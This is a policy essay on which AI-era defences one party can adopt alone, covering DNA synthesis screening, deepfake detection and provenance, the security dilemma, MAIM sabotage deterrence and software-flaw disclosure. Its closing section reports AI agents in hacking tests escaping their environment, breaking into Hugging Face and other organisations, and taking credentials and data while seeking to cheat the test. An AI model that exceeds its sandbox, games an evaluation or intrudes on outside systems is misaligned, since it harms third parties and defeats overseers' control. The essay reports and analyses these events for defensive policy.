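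Each country could check the other's progress without inspecting laboratories, for example by having independent testers place mock orders with the other's suppliers. The two governments would need to agree on who may do this, since an unannounced test could look like a real attempt to buy a pathogen. A buyer refused by a supplier in Shanghai could also try one in Boston the next day, and the Boston supplier would be much more likely to catch them if it knew about the refusal. But sharing reports of refused customers would be harder than arranging tests, because each government would have to tell the other whom it suspects, and some of those people may be its own scientists.

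## Can one party catch deepfakes alone, or does everyone need a shared standard?

If one video generator marks its output as artificial, a forger can switch to one that doesn't. But a platform, newsroom or ministry can run a detector without anyone else's cooperation, because it looks for traces of generation in the file itself. Provenance needs far more cooperation, because other companies have to preserve the record of where content came from and show it to viewers.

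A party acting alone would therefore prefer detection, if detectors were reliable enough.

### How detectors work, and why they fail

Generators leave statistical patterns that cameras don't. Many enlarge a coarse picture step by step, which leaves faint regularities in the fine detail. A face swap leaves a blended edge where the new face meets the original head. Developers train a neural network on real and fake examples to score new files by how much they resemble the fakes. Some detectors score single frames of a video and average the results, while others also look for unnatural changes from one frame to the next.

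Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *VendorBench-100* that each family of generators leaves a different pattern, so a detector that does well on face swaps may fail on fully generated scenes. Small edits are especially hard to find. If a phone's AI tool changes one corner of a genuine photograph, most of the image is still genuine, so a detector that rates the whole image for signs of AI gives it a low score.

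Platforms also shrink and compress uploads, which removes the fine detail that contains many of the traces. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that simple changes in quality defeat most open-source detectors. Compression can mislead developers too. If the fakes in a training set are more compressed than the real clips, a detector can score well just by recognising compression. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes much of the field's apparent progress to shortcuts like this.

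*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) found that open-source deepfake detectors do much worse on real-world material than on older tests. It used 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024 on 88 websites in 52 languages. It measured detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so guessing scores 50%. Compared with older tests, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, which would leave a detector with a near-perfect score little better than guessing. Commercial products did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, and human forensic analysts still outperformed them.

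### What the tests of 2026 found

Newer generators have made the problem worse. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) collected 271 real clips of one person speaking in public, made 2,420 matching fakes with seven recent video generators, and ran nine published detectors on them. The best detector had an AUC of 69.7%, and several were close to 50%, which is equivalent to guessing. When the best detector was set so that its two error rates were equal, it missed 35.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 35.9% of the real clips.

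People were not much help either. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, recognised 52.6% of the fakes and 76% of the real clips. One open-source generator, LTX 2.3, fooled them almost completely when it started from a genuine frame: they called its clips fake 25% of the time, and they called real clips fake 24% of the time. Some detectors did fairly well on the same clips, so they must have used traces that people can't see. (The clips were silent and five seconds long, and a viewer with sound and context might do better.)

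The detectors had learned from a 2019 dataset of manipulated faces, so the test measured the effect of old training data as much as detection itself. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single new generator, its average AUC on other scenes rose from 76% to 82%, and its AUC exceeded 93% on three of the four commercial generators. But training on a different generator's clips lowered the average to 72%. Defenders can partly keep up by retraining, but they don't know in advance which samples will help, so platforms have good reason to share the forgeries they find.

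Deshmukh and colleagues tested commercial image detectors, which their makers update more often. The test used 100 images chosen to be difficult, 79 of which were fake.

| Commercial detector | Fakes caught | Real images wrongly flagged, of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 99% | 3 |
| Reality Defender | 84% | 2 |
| TruthScan | 35% | 0 |
| Hive | 30% | 0 |
| Sightengine | 25% | 0 |

Some of this spread comes from the detectors' settings rather than their ability. TruthScan's AUC was 92%, so it usually scored fakes above real images, but at the standard cut-off it flagged only the most obvious fakes. A customer could lower the cut-off to catch more, but this would also raise more false alarms. It is hard to tell how many more from only 21 real images, because a detector that wrongly flags none of them could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 13%.

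### Why most flagged clips are genuine

False alarms matter so much because most clips are real. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine clips. Out of a million clips:

- 1,000 are fake, and the detector flags 900 of them.
- 999,000 are genuine, and the detector flags 49,950 of them.

Of the 50,850 flagged clips, 900 (1.8%) are fake. A platform that removed every flagged clip would delete about 55 genuine clips for each fake. For half of the flagged clips to be fake, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%, and confirming a rate that low would require testing thousands of real clips. With the best DF26 detector, at the setting where both error rates are 35.9%, only 0.18% of flagged clips would be fake, compared with 0.1% of clips picked at random.

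The same imperfect detector is much more useful to a bank's fraud team that checks only calls with unusual requests to move money. If one in ten of those calls is fake, then out of 1,000 calls the detector flags 90 fakes and 45 genuine callers, so two thirds of its alarms are right. A party can make this improvement alone by choosing where to use the detector and having a person check what it flags.

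Large platforms can't narrow the question that way, but they can make mistakes easier to correct. YouTube introduced its own detection system in May 2026 and lets creators remove the labels it applies, though not labels based on more reliable signals. Such remedies are uncommon. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal when the platform mislabels human work as AI-generated.

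### Marking content at its source

Provenance relies on signed records rather than guesses from traces. The main standard for these records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body that includes camera makers, news organisations and AI companies. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares a credential to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file.

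When a photographer takes a picture, the camera computes a short code, or hash, from the image and puts it in a record with details such as the camera model. It signs the record with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the image afterwards, its hash no longer matches the signed one. An editing program that supports the standard adds its own entry, for example that the user cropped the picture, and signs the new version. An AI generator can sign its output the same way, recording that a machine made it.

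A forger can't easily alter such a record without breaking the signature, but anyone can remove it just by taking a screenshot, which creates a new file without the record.

Invisible watermarks are harder to lose because they are in the content itself. Google's SynthID makes tiny changes to an image's pixels or a recording's sound that matching software can detect. According to Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), these marks can survive cropping, compression and screenshots. However, a European Broadcasting Union guide mentions a Reuters test in July in which Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

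For text, the generator uses a secret key to favour certain words among equally suitable ones, and a detector with the key can find the pattern in a long enough passage. Rewriting the sentences or translating them into another language and back removes the pattern.

In its voluntary code of practice, the EU asks AI companies to use both signed records and watermarks, because signed records carry more information and watermarks last longer, as ChannelNews' *AI Act* explains. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, describes a further layer in which the publisher keeps a fingerprint of the original's appearance in a database. Someone who finds a copy without its signed record can then look the record up.

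### The mark has to survive the journey

A viewer benefits from a signed record only if the camera or generator creates it, the editor keeps it, the platform keeps it, and the viewer's app displays it. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the record reaches the viewer 66% of the time.

The beginning of this chain is fairly well developed. Rivals can evidently agree on a standard when they give up little by doing so. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that by late 2025 most major camera makers and editing platforms supported C2PA's standard. Competing AI companies have also begun to share a watermark, and OpenAI's output now carries Google's SynthID.

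Platforms have been the least reliable part of AI labeling. In a March 2026 test described in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tried 17 files from ten tools. Fifteen of the files carried a standard machine-readable signal.

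| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Share labelled, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

In the September test, the four platforms together labelled 61% of uploads. Labelling has probably improved, but the tests used different tools, and 17 files are too few to measure Instagram's progress precisely. Some results also got worse. YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI in March, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, but missed the one OpenAI video in the September test.

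Labels can also be easy to overlook. In a larger sample of posts, only 60% of Instagram's labels were directly visible, and viewers had to open the description to find the rest. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own files again, the platforms had removed most of the metadata. The signals that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools look for had survived, which supports the case for watermarks. But when someone reposts such a file elsewhere, most viewers have no convenient way to read its watermark.

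Checking for deepfakes is awkward because each company's tool mostly recognises that company's output. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* looked at 13 large providers in August and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the other providers' detectors caught every image its own company had generated. Someone with a suspicious clip and no idea where it came from may have to try every available detector, and negative results from all of them don't show that the clip is real. A newsroom with a confidential leak may not want to upload it to an AI company.

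### What a missing signature tells a viewer

Signatures on genuine material could expose fakes indirectly, if people came to distrust anything unsigned. This is the idea behind "fingerprinting real media", which Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, prefers to trying to identify AI output.

Suppose again that one item in 1,000 is fake, that no fake has a valid signature, and that a share *s* of genuine items does. The chance that an unsigned item is fake is

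0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × (1 − *s*))

| Share of genuine items with a signature (*s*) | Chance that an unsigned item is fake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 1% |
| 99% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 50% |

If 90% of genuine material were signed, a viewer who distrusted every unsigned item would be wrong 99 times in 100. Most of the benefit comes from signing the last 1%, which includes material from old archives, cheap phones and people who have no interest in standards. Lost signatures make this worse. If every camera in the world signed its pictures but only 66% of the signatures reached viewers, about 0.3% of unsigned items would be fake.

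Marking AI output helps even if only one company does it, because a viewer who finds a mark immediately learns that the content is AI-generated, and it helps more with each company that joins. But marks mostly identify content from careless or honest users. Even if 99% of AI videos carried marks, the videos made to deceive would be concentrated in the other 1%.

Evidence from social media is consistent with this. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for posts about subjects such as war, floods and Donald Trump and examined 400 of them. They identified 43 as deepfakes, of which 14, or 33%, carried a platform's AI label. With so few deepfakes, the true share could be between about a fifth and a half, and the researchers, like the platforms, may have missed the most convincing ones. Labels were more common on posts found through words like "madewithai", whose creators were open about using AI.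 Across both groups of posts, the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

Labelling only some AI content may backfire. Some earlier studies found that once people get used to labels, they are more inclined to believe misleading AI content that has no label.

### The law in December 2026

Companies have moved faster since governments began to require marks.

| Rules | What they require | Whom they bind |
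|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, marking | Machine-readable marks on AI text, images, audio and video | Providers of generative AI |
| EU: AI Act, disclosure | A visible notice on deepfakes and on some AI text about public affairs | Organisations and professionals who use AI to make them |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Measures against systemic risks, with labelling as one option | Platforms with over 45 million EU users |
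| California: AI Transparency Act | Hidden marks, an optional visible label and a free detector, for images, video and audio | Providers with over a million monthly users |
| China: 2025 labelling measures | Visible labels and hidden metadata | AI services, and platforms that distribute their output |

The EU's marking duty took effect for new systems on 2 August 2026 and for older ones on 2 December, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is too early to know how well companies are complying with a deadline that passed this month. The code of practice that asks for two layers of marks is optional, but a company that ignores it must show another way of meeting the law, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). By August, 82 companies had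 signed the part on marking.

The European rules have two large gaps. People who make deepfakes for purely personal reasons don't have to disclose them, which may exempt a good share of social media posters. The Digital Services Act also recommends labels without strictly requiring them, though under EU election guidance, large platforms should keep labels on content that users share within the platform, as *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes.

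California's current AI disclosure duties, which began on 2 August 2026, cover only AI providers (Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). From January 2027, large platforms must also check what they distribute for standard provenance data, and cameras first produced for sale in the state from 2028 must offer their owners the option of a hidden mark (BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853*). China's measures, which have applied to platforms since September 2025, combine provenance with detection. Platforms must check uploads for hidden marks and label material as suspected AI output when they find other traces of generation.

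As with DNA screening, a large market can spread such rules abroad without a treaty, but only to companies that want to sell there. Marking may spread more easily than screening, because a company that has built a watermark for Europe can use it everywhere else with little extra work.

### Unmarked, stripped and forged

A forger can avoid all these rules by running an open-weight model on a private computer and switching off the step that adds the mark. At least for short clips of a person talking, this no longer means accepting a worse fake, as it might have in 2024. Anyone can download LTX 2.3, the generator whose clips the DF26 volunteers couldn't tell from real footage. Even a provider that adds marks may use weak ones. One commercial video tool in the September test added only a visible logo, which a forger can crop out.

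Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* raises a different problem, forged marks, which someone may use to pass off human work as a machine's. A politician embarrassed by a genuine video could run it through an AI editor that brightens the picture and adds a watermark. The watermark would be accurate, since AI did alter the file, but many viewers would conclude that the event never happened. Meta caused similar confusion in 2024, without anyone intending to deceive, when its "Made with AI" label appeared on photographs that people had only retouched. It changed the wording to "AI info", as Axios' *AI's detection gap opens new vulnerabilities* (2024) reports.

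A picture with a valid signature can still be false. A photographer can point a signing camera at a screen showing a deepfake, and the camera will correctly certify that it took the picture.

### The excuse that a real recording is fake

Deepfakes also help people who want to deny genuine evidence, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. Detectors are a poor answer to it. With a 5% false-alarm rate, one genuine recording in 20 gets flagged, and an accused official can try several products. If ten detectors made independent errors at that rate, there would be a 40% chance that at least one called a given genuine recording fake. (Real detectors share some of their errors, so the true figure would be lower.)

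A signature from the camera is better evidence, because it lets a witness show that nobody has altered the file since a particular device recorded it. But the witnesses who most need to be believed may have good reasons not to sign, since details about the device, time or place could lead the police to someone who filmed them. C2PA's standard doesn't require a name and lets people leave out some details, but a cautious witness may still prefer to send a file with no record.

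This conflict grows as signing spreads. If 99.9% of genuine recordings were signed, half of the unsigned videos would still be genuine, by the arithmetic above. But the official could say that an unsigned video was as likely as not to be fake, and he would be right on average.

### What one institution gains by signing its own statements

Scammers have used synthetic videos of the Governor of the Bank of Italy to promote investments. The bank could sign every official video, publish the originals on its website and tell people that it does so. No other bank, camera maker or platform would have to join.

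A journalist who receives a doubtful clip can then compare it with the signed original in a minute or two. If somebody has changed a figure in the Governor's speech, the signature won't match. Because the bank signs nearly all its official statements, a video presented as one is suspicious if it has no signed original, even if nobody else signs theirs. The bank also controls every step on its own website, so no platform can strip the record before a visitor sees it.

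Signing may improve an institution's reputation too. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed people six previews of news articles, with or without a provenance label on the picture. The labels made the pictures seem more credible and increased trust in the news source, which gives a newspaper a selfish reason to start signing before its competitors do. The study doesn't show that readers got better at recognising fakes, and a forger could put a convincing fake label on an unsigned picture.

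The scam's targets benefit least from signing. They see a deepfake of the Governor in an advertisement, on a platform that may not display signatures, and probably never visit the bank's website. Signing also doesn't help the bank disown a supposedly secret recording, because nobody would expect a secret recording to be signed.

Changing a procedure can work better than detection or provenance against fraud that targets a particular organisation. Deshmukh and colleagues mention a multinational company that lost tens of millions of dollars to impersonators on a video call. A company can require its staff to ring back on a number they already have before sending money, and to get a second person's approval for large sums. Both rules work as well against a perfect forgery as against a poor one, and the company can introduce them this week.

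## Do one side's defences alarm its rivals, or help them?

A company that makes its staff ring back to confirm a request before sending money threatens only fraudsters. States can't always protect themselves without threatening others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts a householder who puts bars on her windows, which alarms only criminals, with Britain before the First World War. Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships threatened Germany's trade and colonies. This problem is called the security dilemma. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, whatever it intends. The others may then arm in response, and everyone can end up worse off.

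Jervis argues that the strength of the security dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether other states can tell a defensive measure from an offensive one. These two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive and offensive measures look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
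| Others can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

He gives the second factor more weight because a clear difference between defensive and offensive measures nearly removes the dilemma, while an advantage for defence only weakens it. He gives forts and warning systems as examples of measures that can't be used to invade.

In practice, the difference between offence and defence often depends on the situation. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, but Egypt couldn't have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its troops. In 1936 the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once German forts could keep the French army out, which would free Germany to act elsewhere.

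### Why a missile shield can look like a threat

A missile shield can alarm a rival, even though destroying an incoming warhead hurts nobody. During the Cold War, neither superpower could protect its cities, and each relied on the other's fear of retaliation to prevent an attack. A state that made its own cities safe could attack without that fear.

Suppose that country B has 200 warheads, and that country A has 100 interceptors, each of which hits its target half the time. If B launches everything, A shoots down about 50 warheads and the other 150 arrive, so the shield is nearly useless. But if A strikes first and destroys 180 of B's warheads, A can fire five interceptors at each of the remaining 20. Each warhead then has a 1 in 32 chance of getting through, and on average fewer than one does. The shield works best for the side that attacks first, which is why B has reason to fear it. (The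 numbers are invented.)

The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this in 1972 by signing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each side to two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors at each. In effect, they agreed to leave most of their people unprotected. Jervis explains that some supporters of arms control opposed defending cities but favoured defending missile fields, because that protected a country's ability to retaliate. The United States left the treaty in 2002. When it announced a national missile shield called Golden Dome in 2025, China and Russia jointly condemned the plan as destabilising.

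AI may make such fears worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe worries that advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missiles or build an impenetrable missile shield. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat these systems even if a superintelligent AI designed them. He may well be right, but a government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

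### Which AI defences should worry a rival?

The ABM case suggests asking whether a rival relies on the weakness that a defence removes, as well as whether the equipment could help an attack. Below, I apply both questions to the main defences.

| Defence | Could it help its owner attack? | Does a rival rely on the weakness it removes? |
|---|---|---|
| Wastewater testing | Hardly | No |
| Respirators and air filters | Only by protecting the attacker's own people | Only if it plans a biological attack |
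| Synthesis screening | No | No |
| Deepfake detection and provenance | Hardly | Its propagandists may |
| Patching and network separation | Not directly | Its spies and military hackers do |
| A model that finds software flaws | Yes | Its spies and military hackers do |
| Missile defence of cities | Yes, by making a first strike safer | Yes, for nuclear deterrence |
| Fortified AI data centres | Yes, by protecting any military AI inside | Perhaps, if it counts on being able to sabotage them |

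A state planning to release a contagious virus would first want respirators to protect its own population. But no major power openly bases its security on being able to infect its rivals, so a respirator stockpile doesn't remove a capability that other states need. The owner can also reassure rivals by publishing the stockpile's size. Secretly vaccinating an army against one rare disease would be more suspicious, because it would suggest that someone knows which pathogen will be used. If attack has the advantage in biology, these defences mostly belong in Jervis's bottom-left world, where a country can protect itself without alarming others but still has to fear aggression.

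Defensive work on software is harder to tell apart from offensive work, because a model often proves that a flaw is real by writing a working attack. Its owner could direct the same model at a rival's systems. Jervis found the same difficulty with submarines. To learn whether its own submarines are safe, a navy has to study how to hunt submarines, and the other side will see that research as a threat. A published fix is evidence of defensive use, but it doesn't show how many other flaws the model's owner has kept secret.

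Patching and network separation mostly inconvenience a rival's spies. A country whose power grid can run for weeks without the internet might be slightly more willing to start a cyber conflict, but the grid would still be vulnerable to missiles. Resilience also has a calming effect. Jervis argues that states that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what others do instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. He thinks it is best for a state to have protection that can't be used to threaten others, but still have a lot to lose if cooperation breaks down.

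### Deterring a bid for AI dominance with sabotage

The clearest conflict between protection and stability concerns the data centres where companies train the most advanced models. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence that depends on those data centres being vulnerable. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might be able to overpower every other state.
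2. Its rivals couldn't rely on promises that it wouldn't.
3. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, beginning with covert interference and cyberattacks and, if those failed, bombing the data centre.
4. A state that expects this has good reason not to try.

They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is a threat to disable an AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence is a threat to retaliate after an attack. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

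A company that protects its data centre against intruders follows ordinary good practice, but it also weakens this threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* addresses this conflict by comparing it with the ABM Treaty. It calls attempts to fortify large data centres prohibitively difficult and unwise, and recommends that states reach understandings not to do so. It also recommends building data centres in remote places, presumably so that an attack would kill fewer people. If a rival hardened its AI projects while refusing transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of its hostile intentions.

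But the same strategy calls for developers to protect their models' weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. In principle a developer could do both by making the weights hard to copy while leaving the power supply and cooling exposed. A supporter of MAIM could also accept less than the strongest security. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists "Don't pursue cybersecurity level 5" among the policies that would follow from preferring MAIM to a race. Level 5, the top of a RAND scale, is meant to withstand the most capable states.

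I doubt that this compromise would last. Once open-weight models catch up, criminals may get attack tools like those of today's intelligence services, so weaknesses left for a rival's spies may soon let others in too. Cyber sabotage also often begins with the same access that a thief needs, so if a developer closes off that access, the remaining threats are mostly physical. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if it depended on missiles alone. Partial hardening could therefore leave a frightened rival with fewer mild options and the same reason to act.

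### The case against relying on MAIM

Critics doubt that MAIM would work even if data centres stayed vulnerable. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare it with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A missile launch is unmistakable, but it isn't clear which step in AI development should trigger sabotage, so a state could advance in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Rivals may not know how far a project has got. An attack may not do permanent damage, because the developer can rebuild or move training elsewhere. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on how hard it is to judge a rival's progress, and MIRI's *Refining MAIM* concludes that the current proposal doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they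 count planes or missiles.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can be vague and still deter. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, since rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give others time to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) takes the middle view that stability would require each side to see enough of the other's work and be able to sabotage it, and that states could increase both abilities if they wanted to.

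Wildeford and Delaney also describe the opposite strategy, in which a country hardens its AI projects, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without good coordination.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for the main steps. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%. If he is right, a country that leaves its data centres exposed to support MAIM has about a 75% chance of getting no such restraint in return. These are one person's guesses, and the country's choice would change the odds.

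This disagreement affects very few buildings. A hospital can fix its computers and a state can buy respirators without making it harder for anyone to stop a superintelligence project.

### Fixes that protect the rival too

Rivals use much of the same open-source software. When an American company's model finds a flaw in cURL and the maintainers release a fix, a Chinese phone maker can install it too. Glasswing's work on open-source code could therefore help companies that the programme excluded. In the terms of the earlier payoff table, A's patch can benefit B without leaving A worse off.

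Publishing a fix also creates a temporary danger, because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Mosk cites earlier research which found that attacks on a flaw can increase by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. Suppose the number of unpatched machines halves every month on A's side and every three months on B's. A month after the release, 50% of A's machines and 79% of B's are still exposed. If attackers didn't already know about the flaw, A's fix makes B less safe for a while. But B can solve this by patching faster, which doesn't require A's permission.

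### When a state keeps a flaw secret

A state that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to the maker or keep it for spying and war. Reporting the flaw makes its rivals' computers safer along with its own, while keeping it leaves its own hospitals exposed to anyone else who finds it. Jervis observes that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and a secret software flaw depends entirely on surprise.

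The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose current charter dates from 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. Officials from defence, intelligence, commerce and other departments consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to discover the flaw, and what the government would gain by keeping it secret. The charter says that disclosure is usually in the national interest, but agreements with contractors or allies can restrict what the government may reveal. Outsiders can't check most of the decisions.

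The US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for years before hackers stole its attack tool and published it in April 2017. In May, the WannaCry attack, which the United States blames on North Korea, used the flaw to lock computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

Since 2021, China has required companies that supply network products there to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, often before a fix exists. It also bars people who find flaws from giving unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. The ministry can use the reports to warn Chinese operators, but the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry shares them with bodies including an arm of China's main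 civilian intelligence agency. A foreign company may therefore worry that a flaw it reports for defensive reasons will help Chinese hackers.

AI makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. If others have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, they have a 46% chance of finding it within a year. If better models raise the monthly chance to 20%, the yearly chance rises to 93%. A flaw that a state wanted to save for a war would probably be useless or known to someone else by then. A state with a good model can also find replacements more easily, so it loses less by reporting each flaw. Both effects favour disclosing ordinary flaws. A state would be most tempted to keep the few that other people's models repeatedly miss, and those may become more valuable as defenders fix the rest.

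### Keeping the best tools from a rival's defenders

Fixes to shared code don't remove the flaws in a company's own products. Anthropic already withheld its services from China and Russia, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners in such countries, wherever they operate. Huawei, Lenovo and the Russian security company Kaspersky therefore couldn't use Mythos Preview to check their software. The ban is one company's policy, but it works much like an export control. Mosk argues that it makes software more secure in some countries than in others.

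The size of the asymmetry is unclear. Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, have their own models, and the best have been catching up with what Mythos Preview could do in April. But a Chinese official still has some reason to see the programme as more than defensive. A model that finds flaws in Microsoft's products can also find them in Huawei's, and Huawei can't use the model to fix them first. This is close to the situation Jervis warns about, in which one state's invulnerability becomes a base for exploiting others.

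Anthropic can't give the model to everyone, because any defender who received it could also use it to attack. One possible compromise is to share the model's findings but not the model, as Anthropic already does with some enterprise customers. It could test Chinese products from outside and report any flaws to their makers. The makers would have to tell their government within two days, so each report might also give Chinese hackers a new way to attack everyone else who uses the product. But leaving the flaws unreported would also put Americans and Europeans at risk, because many of them use Lenovo laptops.

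### Does better protection encourage risk-taking?

People who feel safer may take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety rules for cars had led people to drive less carefully, cancelling much of the benefit. Similarly, an AI developer who hears that hospitals patch their software quickly and that DNA suppliers screen their orders may release a powerful model sooner, and a government with a resilient power grid may behave more aggressively abroad.

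Extra risk-taking makes things worse overall only if it outweighs the protection. If a defence prevents 80% of the harm from each attempted misuse, total harm rises only if attempts increase more than fivefold. People don't always respond so strongly, or at all. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that American seat-belt laws saved lives, and they found no significant sign that drivers became more careless. People also have to notice that they are protected before they take more risks because of it, and few will change their behaviour because of an air filter in the ceiling.

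Vulnerability can encourage dangerous behaviour too. After the Napoleonic Wars, Austria had strong neighbours on every side and claimed a right to intervene in other countries before revolutions could spread. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait. Germany's forts in the 1930s encouraged aggression instead, because Germany wanted to expand and the forts made that easier. Whether protection makes a state more patient or more reckless therefore depends a good deal on what it already wants.

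With AI, the people taking the risk are often not the people the defence protects. A company that releases a model early doesn't suffer the harm to a hospital it endangers, so it may take more risk than the hospital would accept. A government can limit this by keeping its model release rules as strict as before while defences improve. Developers will ask it to relax the rules, and it will need good measurements of how well the defences work to decide whether to agree.

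## Which AI dangers remain however well one side defends itself?

Some dangers remain even if one side carries out every defence described so far and does it well. A hospital can patch its computers and a state can stockpile respirators, but neither has any say over how carefully somebody else trains the next AI model. These dangers remain for six main reasons, each of which calls for a different remedy.

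| Why the danger remains | What one side's defences still reduce | What they leave | What else would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival loses control of its own AI | Damage to the defender's systems and people | The AI keeps running elsewhere | The rival warns others and shuts it down |
| Competition rewards haste | Harm from each accident | The pressure to hurry | Safety rules that bind competitors too |
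| The failure starts inside the defender | Little, unless it also watches itself | Mistakes its own staff overlook | Outside evaluators with real access |
| Other people are unprotected | Spread and damage at home | Infections, losses and bad software from outside | Help for the unprotected |
| Nobody knows an adequate defence | Some of the harm, for a while | Most of the harm | Nobody builds the dangerous thing |
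| Strong defences upset the balance of power | Threats to the defender's own deterrent | Rivals' fear, and abuse by the defender | Limits on the defences and checks on their owner |

### When another developer loses control

A government can disconnect its own power grid from the internet, but it has no right to switch off a machine in a rival's data centre and may not know which machine is causing the trouble.

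Hugging Face, the AI-sharing platform, was in roughly this position in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off. The models, running as many separate agents, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, looking for ways to cheat on the test. About 700 agents took part, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

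According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models or software it distributes to the public. Such changes could have spread the damage to many other organisations.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion by itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that language models sorting its security alerts helped to flag the attack, and that other models reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. This was a success for unilateral defence, since the company removed the intruders and began replacing credentials without knowing who was behind the attack. Luck may also have helped, because METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July,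 and it doesn't know why they ended.

But Hugging Face couldn't reach the source. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert on OpenAI's own network started an investigation, and on 20 July OpenAI connected the two events and began shutting the tests down.

The news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models had broken into three organisations. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted hadn't noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third.

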